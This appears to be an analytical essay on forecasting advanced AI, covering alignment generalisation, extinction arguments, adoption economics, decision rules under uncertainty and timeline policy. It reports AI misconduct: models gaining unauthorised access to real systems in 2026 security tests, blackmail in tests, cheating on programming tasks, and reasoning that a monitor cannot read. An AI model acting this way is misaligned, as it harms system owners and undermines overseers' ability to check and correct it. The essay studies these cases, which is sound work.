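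In *Interpretability team priorities update*, however, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice training, because Kutasov and colleagues found large differences between methods. They had to run experiments to find out which methods carried over, and they say they don't fully understand why some worked better.

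Real incidents suggest that models' known faults can also affect real systems. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that Anthropic was running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so a reader of those reports could have predicted the kind of misconduct, though not the particular incidents.

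Forecasts about the next model in familiar situations are reasonable, especially if researchers test that model on situations they kept out of its training. Forecasts about much more capable systems are weaker. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. More capable models may also be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

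Tests also miss rare misconduct. A model that misbehaves once in a million tasks has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks, but would misbehave about a hundred times a day if people gave it 100 million tasks a day.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Those views are consistent if good behaviour today is only weak evidence about much more capable systems.

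### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we can predict the outcome of advanced AI without predicting the path to it. They separate "easy calls" about the future from hard ones. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their easy calls: you will almost certainly lose the lottery, although nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can track every molecule.

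*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, gives an example from chess. An ordinary player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, because that would take equal skill, but anyone can predict that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a smarter AI's actions to be harder to predict, but its success in reaching its goal to be easier to predict.

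Predicting the winner at chess doesn't even require a theory of how the players think. Chess ratings come from past results, and a player whose rating is $D$ points higher than the opponent's should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. But the formula depends on a huge record of games played under fixed rules, and nobody has a record of contests between superintelligent AI and humanity. A large enough head start can also outweigh skill. Stockfish would lose to a grandmaster if it began without its queen and both rooks.

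Skill also counts for less where tiny disturbances decide the outcome. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that a superintelligence couldn't predict most details of a chaotic system, though it could often predict the statistics. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that an intelligent agent can avoid the problem by steering, as an expert pinball player does by keeping the ball where it is easy to control. People also cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. This reply weakens the case for chaos as a defence against superintelligence, but it doesn't show how large an advantage intelligence gives outside a game.

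The chess example also assumes that we know what the AI is trying to do. Stockfish's programmers told it what counts as winning, but today's leading AI systems acquire their goals in training. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. After its makers release it, it finds some red paint and starts painting the ground red, because it learned to value red ground. An observer who was sure the robot would succeed, but thought its goal was to find the square, would have been wrong about what it would do.

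Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this difficulty in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the book's website. They explain that two minds that are very good at both predicting and steering the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but may steer it towards different outcomes. Greater capability therefore makes an AI more likely to reach its goal, but we can't infer the goal from it.

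They forecast extinction by treating this uncertainty much like the lottery. They think an AI's eventual goals are practically impossible to predict and that few possible goals would be good for people. But a lottery draws its numbers at random, whereas developers train an AI repeatedly to behave well. Suppose only one possible goal in a million is safe. If training makes each safe goal a thousand times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance of a safe AI is still only 0.1%. If it makes them ten million times as likely, the chance is 91%. The forecast therefore requires an estimate of how strongly training favors safe goals, as well as how rare they are.

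### The missing theory and the authors' reply

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that predictions of this kind are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They run an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They want the theory to make testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, but don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence itself. They say a colleague who brings biscuits to work could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely catch it plotting against them.

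They also dispute the book's main analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change a brain only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life. AI training adjusts the network directly, so they compare it with learning. A child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

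In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people can eventually understand intelligence, partly because it follows regular patterns. Humans chipped stone axes and later designed nuclear reactors with the same kind of brain, without evolving a special region for each task. Researchers also understand some parts of intelligence, such as how to weigh a simple explanation against one that fits the evidence better. But Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument doesn't depend on any of this, because a superhuman AI could kill everyone even if nobody could ever understand it.

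Yudkowsky and Soares are right that something can be dangerous even if people don't understand it. Long before chemistry, anyone could predict that a burning thatched roof would destroy the house, because people had seen houses burn. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so this argument supports treating AI as a possible danger but not a near-certain one. To show that the danger is nearly certain, they need evidence about which goals training produces, and a theory of intelligence is one of the few things that could provide it in advance.

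Someone who can predict an endpoint can usually predict some of the steps towards it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be in the sky next month. Yudkowsky and Soares point to present-day signs that they say fit their theory that AI has alien drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. Both sides can explain the same behaviour, so it does little to show which is right. A prediction about the next generation of models, written down in advance, would be more useful.

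Whether today's evidence counts also depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues expect many steps in between. They compare AI at this middle stage to Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If this stage lasts years, developers can find and fix problems as they have with cars and planes. If it lasts months, perhaps because AI is doing the research, they may have little time to do so.

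### Is a smarter agent unpredictable in principle?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a more radical claim, that nobody can reliably predict whether a highly intelligent AI will be safe. One argument for it builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues imagined an AI that runs some other program and starts hurting people if that program ever stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an AI was safe could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no checker can work for every possible AI.

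Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that this result leaves open whether a particular AI system can be checked. By the same reasoning, no checker can tell for every possible program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators by writing programs they can check. AI developers likewise need to check only the system they plan to use, not every possible system. They must still show that their system is one that people can check, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no promising way to do that yet.

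They then offer an argument of their own:

1. No intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through.
2. If a simple method could predict whether an AI's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to itself and know the result in advance.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

This argument is about certainty, which forecasters don't usually need. It also assumes that predicting whether a decision will stay within broad limits is as hard as predicting the decision itself. You can know that you won't damage the cinema tonight without knowing which film you will choose. Similarly, a few lines of code can use the chess rating formula to predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner, and Stockfish could run that code before working out its first move.

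Some safety forecasts don't depend on predicting an AI's decisions. An AI with no connection to the internet can't attack a website, whatever it decides. Such forecasts can still fail through human error. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

### Fast and slow adoption

Even if an AI can do a job and behaves well, it has no direct effect on the economy until people use it. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers: the share of work AI could do, the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, and the average cost saving. The first row below gives Acemoglu's estimate, and the others change one number at a time.

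| | AI could do | Using it would pay | Average saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Much more capable AI | 80% | 23% | 14% | 2.6% |
| Wider use as well | 80% | 80% | 14% | 9% |
| Larger savings as well | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

A capability forecast mainly helps estimate the first number. Two people could agree that AI will soon be able to do 80% of work and still expect gains that differ by a factor of twelve. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which many people who expect a large effect consider most important.

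The case for fast adoption begins with falling prices, which don't require AI to become more capable than it is now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a fixed AI task gets at least four times cheaper every year, even if spending on computers stops growing. At that rate, computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They also expect customers to be able to switch easily between suppliers, which would make AI's work a cheap commodity.

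They also give three reasons why costs could fall more slowly. The most useful AI might need far more computation than today's. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it. Companies might also use much of their new computing power for AI research instead of for serving customers.

Electricity shows why adoption can take decades even when a technology works. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and took about two more decades to pass half. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a single steam engine that drove them through shafts and belts. They got the main benefit of electricity only when they redesigned their factories and gave each machine its own motor.

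Radiology shows how a job can outlast the automation of its best-known task. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to overtake people in the field by about 2021. A 2013 study in Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, carried out procedures and talked to other doctors. If AI did all the interpretation, the same patients would still need 64% of the radiologists' time. If the number of patients then grew by 3% a year, in about 15 years hospitals would need as many radiologists as they did before. Rules about who may sign a report, and who pays when it is wrong, could slow the change further.

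Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AGI might be what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for society to adapt. The comparison with electricity works best while AI does parts of jobs, because companies then have to reorganise the rest of the work around it. An AI that could do whole jobs would let someone start a company without employees and compete with existing ones, much as if a factory owner in 1899 could have copied a finished electric factory for almost nothing. Such a company would still need customers, permits and, in many industries, buildings and machines. Adoption could therefore be very fast in software and slow in hospitals, even if the same AI could do the work in both.

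## What uncertainty implies for belief and action

Nobody can forecast the consequences of advanced AI with much confidence. Some people conclude from this that the danger isn't worth worrying about, and others that it is too great to accept. Governments have to choose a policy before anyone can settle the question.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that nobody can predict where a radically new technology will lead beyond the short term. When printing began, no one had any real idea of the changes it would bring. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response," he writes, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He therefore doesn't try to refute predictions of AI catastrophe one by one. He calls extinction a distant possibility, like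 every other imagined future, and concludes that "we should take the plunge."

He also suspects that long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic, because a disaster is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. Tetlock's question about Canada gives this some support, since the experts' probabilities added up to far more than 100% once Tetlock spelled out the scenarios. But spelling out a scenario in detail makes good outcomes seem too likely as well.

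Refusing a risk you can't assess makes sense when you have a safe alternative, but Cowen's strongest point is that he thinks people don't have one. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and little radical technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever happens with AI. Stopping AI would also lead to an unknown future, perhaps one in which China leads, and people would lose AI's help against other threats. If nobody can say which path is more dangerous, people should choose based on the foreseeable benefits.

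This works only if the two dangers roughly balance, and Cowen needs forecasts to show that they do. He predicts that the calm will end, that countries won't cooperate on AI and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but he also says no one is good at making longer-term predictions like these. The two choices also aren't equally reversible, because a country can restart AI development after a pause but nobody can undo extinction.

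A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* argues that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down, even if nobody can predict the long-term effects of nuclear power. Being unable to predict the course of history therefore doesn't refute a technical argument about how an AI system could fail, and that argument has to be examined directly.

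Cowen does forecast AI progress. In the summer of 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that AI has "a clear path for further progress", at a speed that depends on economic and political circumstances. He has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that such people have given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Their success suggests that they understood the demand for AI, but it is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

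### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to expect that things will turn out fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

Alexander considers three ways to rescue the argument:

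- **Base rates.** No major invention has killed humanity, so perhaps AI won't either. But he counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species arose and wiped out its predecessor, which would suggest a risk near 100%.
- **Counting possibilities.** If extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, perhaps its chance is 1%. But anyone can lower that number by splitting the other futures into more detailed ones.
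- **Burden of proof.** Perhaps people should treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

He is right to reject all three, but none of them includes Cowen's point that the results of stopping are uncertain too. Cowen also expects great upheaval from AI, so "it will be fine" is a harsh summary of his view.

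Alexander's own rule for total ignorance also gives answers that depend on how people divide up the possibilities, the same fault he finds in counting futures. The rule is that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. Suppose AI could kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. Someone who knew nothing and treated these as separate statements would give each one 50%, for a total of 150%. Alexander doesn't use the rule to get his own estimate of extinction risk, which was 33%. His main point still holds, because anyone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" is claiming to know something about it.

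### Why ignorance doesn't predict disaster either

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the estimate is rough and uses it to show that several of the most basic debates about AI are unresolved. He wants a pause because he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them in time.

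He bases his estimate on what AI might be able to do, what it might want and how people might act. Unresolved debates alone wouldn't give 50%. Suppose three questions are open, each with an even chance of a bad answer, and the answers are independent. The chance of disaster is 12.5% if it requires three bad answers and 87.5% if one is enough. To choose between these figures, a forecaster has to know how many bad answers it would take to cause disaster.

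Confident people on both sides should become less confident when they consider that their own reasoning may be wrong. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of an AI disaster at 95% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. Each admits an even chance that their argument is mistaken, in which case they would put the risk at 10%. The pessimist's estimate falls to about 53%, and the optimist's rises to about 5%. They still disagree, but neither can call disaster nearly certain or practically impossible.

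### Risk and uncertainty

Economists often describe the problem using a distinction from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds on a roulette wheel. The founders of the first airlines faced uncertainty because they had no record of earlier airlines from which to calculate their odds of success.

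In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows why the difference between known and unknown probabilities might matter. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other contains 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. Preferring it when black wins implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

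Some philosophers and economists call this preference a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to treat a 50% probability based on counting balls differently from one based on knowing nothing. Forecasts of next year's AI test scores are closer to Knight's risk, while forecasts of what superintelligent AI would do to the world are close to pure uncertainty.

### One probability, a range or none

A person facing this kind of uncertainty can state a single best guess, give a range or decline to give any probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes giving a range as holding a set of probabilities and updating each one separately on new evidence.

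Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid would do $100 billion of damage, and a protection programme would prevent it. The government's best guess is that the attack has a 3% chance of happening, but it considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. Whether it should buy the programme depends on the price and on how it handles the uncertainty:

| Price of the programme | Best guess of 3% | Range, any probability may decide | Range, least favourable probability decides | No probability, worst outcome decides |
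|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $5 billion | Don't buy | Either | Buy | Buy |
| $20 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |

A single probability gives an expected damage of $3 billion, so the programme is worth buying for less than that. The range gives an expected damage of between $1 billion and $10 billion. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a rule called maximality, which ranks one option above another only if it does better under every probability in the range. At $5 billion, the programme is worth buying if the chance is 10% but not if it is 1%, so maximality allows either choice.

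Other rules for deciding with a range of probabilities always give an answer. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several, including a cautious rule that judges each option by its least favourable probability and a hopeful rule that judges it by its most favourable. At $5 billion, a decision-maker would buy the programme under the cautious rule but not under the hopeful one. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on how cautious to be, which no forecast can settle.

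Without any probability, the government can compare only the outcomes. If its rule is to avoid the worst outcome, it will pay up to $100 billion for protection, and it would pay as much to prevent equal damage by aliens. But if the protective software could itself bring down the grid, the worst outcome of buying it is $100 billion of damage plus the price. Under the same rule, the government would then not buy it, however unlikely that failure is. Cowen's argument about stopping AI has the same form, because he thinks both choices could end badly.

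A government that states no probability but refuses to pay $0.5 billion for the programme still acts as if the chance of an attack were below 0.5%.

The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out that ranges have their own problem. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if an event happens and win $15 if it doesn't. On the second, the payoffs are swapped. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if you think the chance of the event is somewhere between 10% and 80%, each bet looks bad under some probability in your range, so maximality lets you refuse both. Elga concluded that rational people need single probabilities. Chandler replies that at least one version of the range approach satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, and that Elga hasn't justified the stronger form.

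New evidence can widen a range of probability estimates, even when everyone agrees how strong the evidence is. If a discovery multiplies the odds of disaster by ten, a range of 0.1% to 50% becomes about 1% to 91%.

Even so, a range helps show whether a disagreement matters. People who put the chance of an attack anywhere from 1% to 10% can all agree to buy the programme for $0.5 billion and to refuse it at $20 billion. They need to argue about the probability only if the price is in between.

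### Spreading effort across dates

In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree about AI timelines, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. A narrow forecast would assign almost no chance that well-informed people who disagree with it are right. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from the time of writing. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

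Ord points out that people known for early dates also have broad forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, gives these chances for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| US presidential term | Chance that such AI arrives |
|---|---|
| The current one, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next one, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
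| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2030, but most of his probability falls on other years, and a government that planned only for 2030 would be unprepared for them. Ord warns ministers against choosing whichever date they like on the grounds that experts consider it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

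Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for transformative AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding organisations or training researchers. He expects a new book to need about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and is worth writing if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. By Kokotajlo's figures, a project that has no effect until January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time, so it would have to do 2.7 times as much good.

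One commenter on the essay accepts much of this but thinks most people should still focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives early. Few people are working on that case now, and it is easier to plan for because the world would resemble today's. The commenter also thinks early arrival would be more dangerous, so good work would make more difference. Work aimed at early arrival is also more often useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI comes early.

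Both sides can be partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every doubling of the effort aimed at a given period adds the same benefit. The best way to divide the effort is then in proportion to $p_i w_i$, where $p_i$ is the chance that AI arrives in period $i$ and $w_i$ is how much good the work does if it arrives then. With Kokotajlo's probabilities and some invented values for $w_i$, this gives:

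| AI arrives | Chance | Effect of the work | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% | 3 | 44% |
| By January 2033 | 35% | 2 | 37% |
| Later | 37% | 1 | 19% |

The commenter's reasons support shifting effort towards early dates, but not ignoring the rest. If long projects grow enough to give late dates an effect of 3 as well, those dates should get the largest share of effort, 42%. Ord has seen such growth himself. He helped launch Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, and it now has more than 10,000 members. The case for spreading effort also depends on diminishing returns. If the tenth team preparing for 2028 achieved as much as the first, the best plan would put all effort into the period with the highest value of $p_i w_i$.

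### Plans with triggers

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of trying to agree on when AGI will arrive. Military planners already work this way, preparing for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They also advise governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans. For example, governments should revise plans that assume AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

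Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before it goes on sale. Help for workers can wait until signs such as job losses and falling wages appear, but the government must prepare it earlier because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

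It can be hard to tell when AI has met a trigger. METR's 50% time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, one doubling short of an 80-hour project, or less than four months away at the recent pace. Yet AI had already translated a 500,000-line program into a new programming language, which some people would count as a project of several weeks. Sarma and colleagues expect disputes like this. They warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, and would instead use triggers to structure regular reviews. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to stay difficult, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

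A review helps only if the government still has time to act. Suppose a new law takes 18 months and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon would double five times, growing 32-fold, before the law took effect. If the government started work on the law when AI could manage 80-hour projects, AI could manage projects of about 2,560 hours, more than a year of human work, by the time the law was ready. To be ready for projects that take a month, or 167 hours, the government would have to start when the horizon was about five hours.

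Governments that rely on triggers still need forecasts. They don't have to predict the date of AGI, but they do have to predict how long AI will take to get from the warning sign to the danger, and how long their own response will take. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend would come too late.

### Policies that help whatever the risk

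Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability of extinction to a reasonable skeptic. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reject restrictions on AI development. Sarma and colleagues also recommend measures that are useful in many futures, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test new models, but they leave room for stricter rules that make sense only if AGI is close, as long as governments state that assumption and review the rules.

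In the power-grid example, a government that buys only what is worthwhile at the lowest reasonable probability would buy the programme at $0.5 billion but not at $5 billion. If the true chance of an attack is 10%, refusing would cost it an expected $5 billion. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises this objection, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

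Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. Cowen takes a similar view in the podcast he introduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), arguing that worriers are too willing to give the state more power to deal with a risk that is far from certain. This principle is reasonable for bans and licences, but it applies less to spending on protection, which limits freedom only through taxes.

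The same reader points out that uncertainty also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Choosing a policy that helps in every scenario also requires forecasting its effects in each one. Testing new models probably does help in every scenario, since it is fairly cheap and produces useful information whether AI is dangerous or not. A ban on publishing powerful models is harder to judge, because it might keep them from criminals but might also keep them from people who build defences.

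Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of test scores and economic effects, and agree that a good record on such questions is evidence of skill. They also worry about governments multiplying a small probability by billions of lives. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths. That total doesn't show whether a given measure would help, though it seems to justify almost any. A pause that changed the risk by a tenth would prevent or add about 3 million expected deaths, depending on whether it lowered or raised the risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the probabilities.
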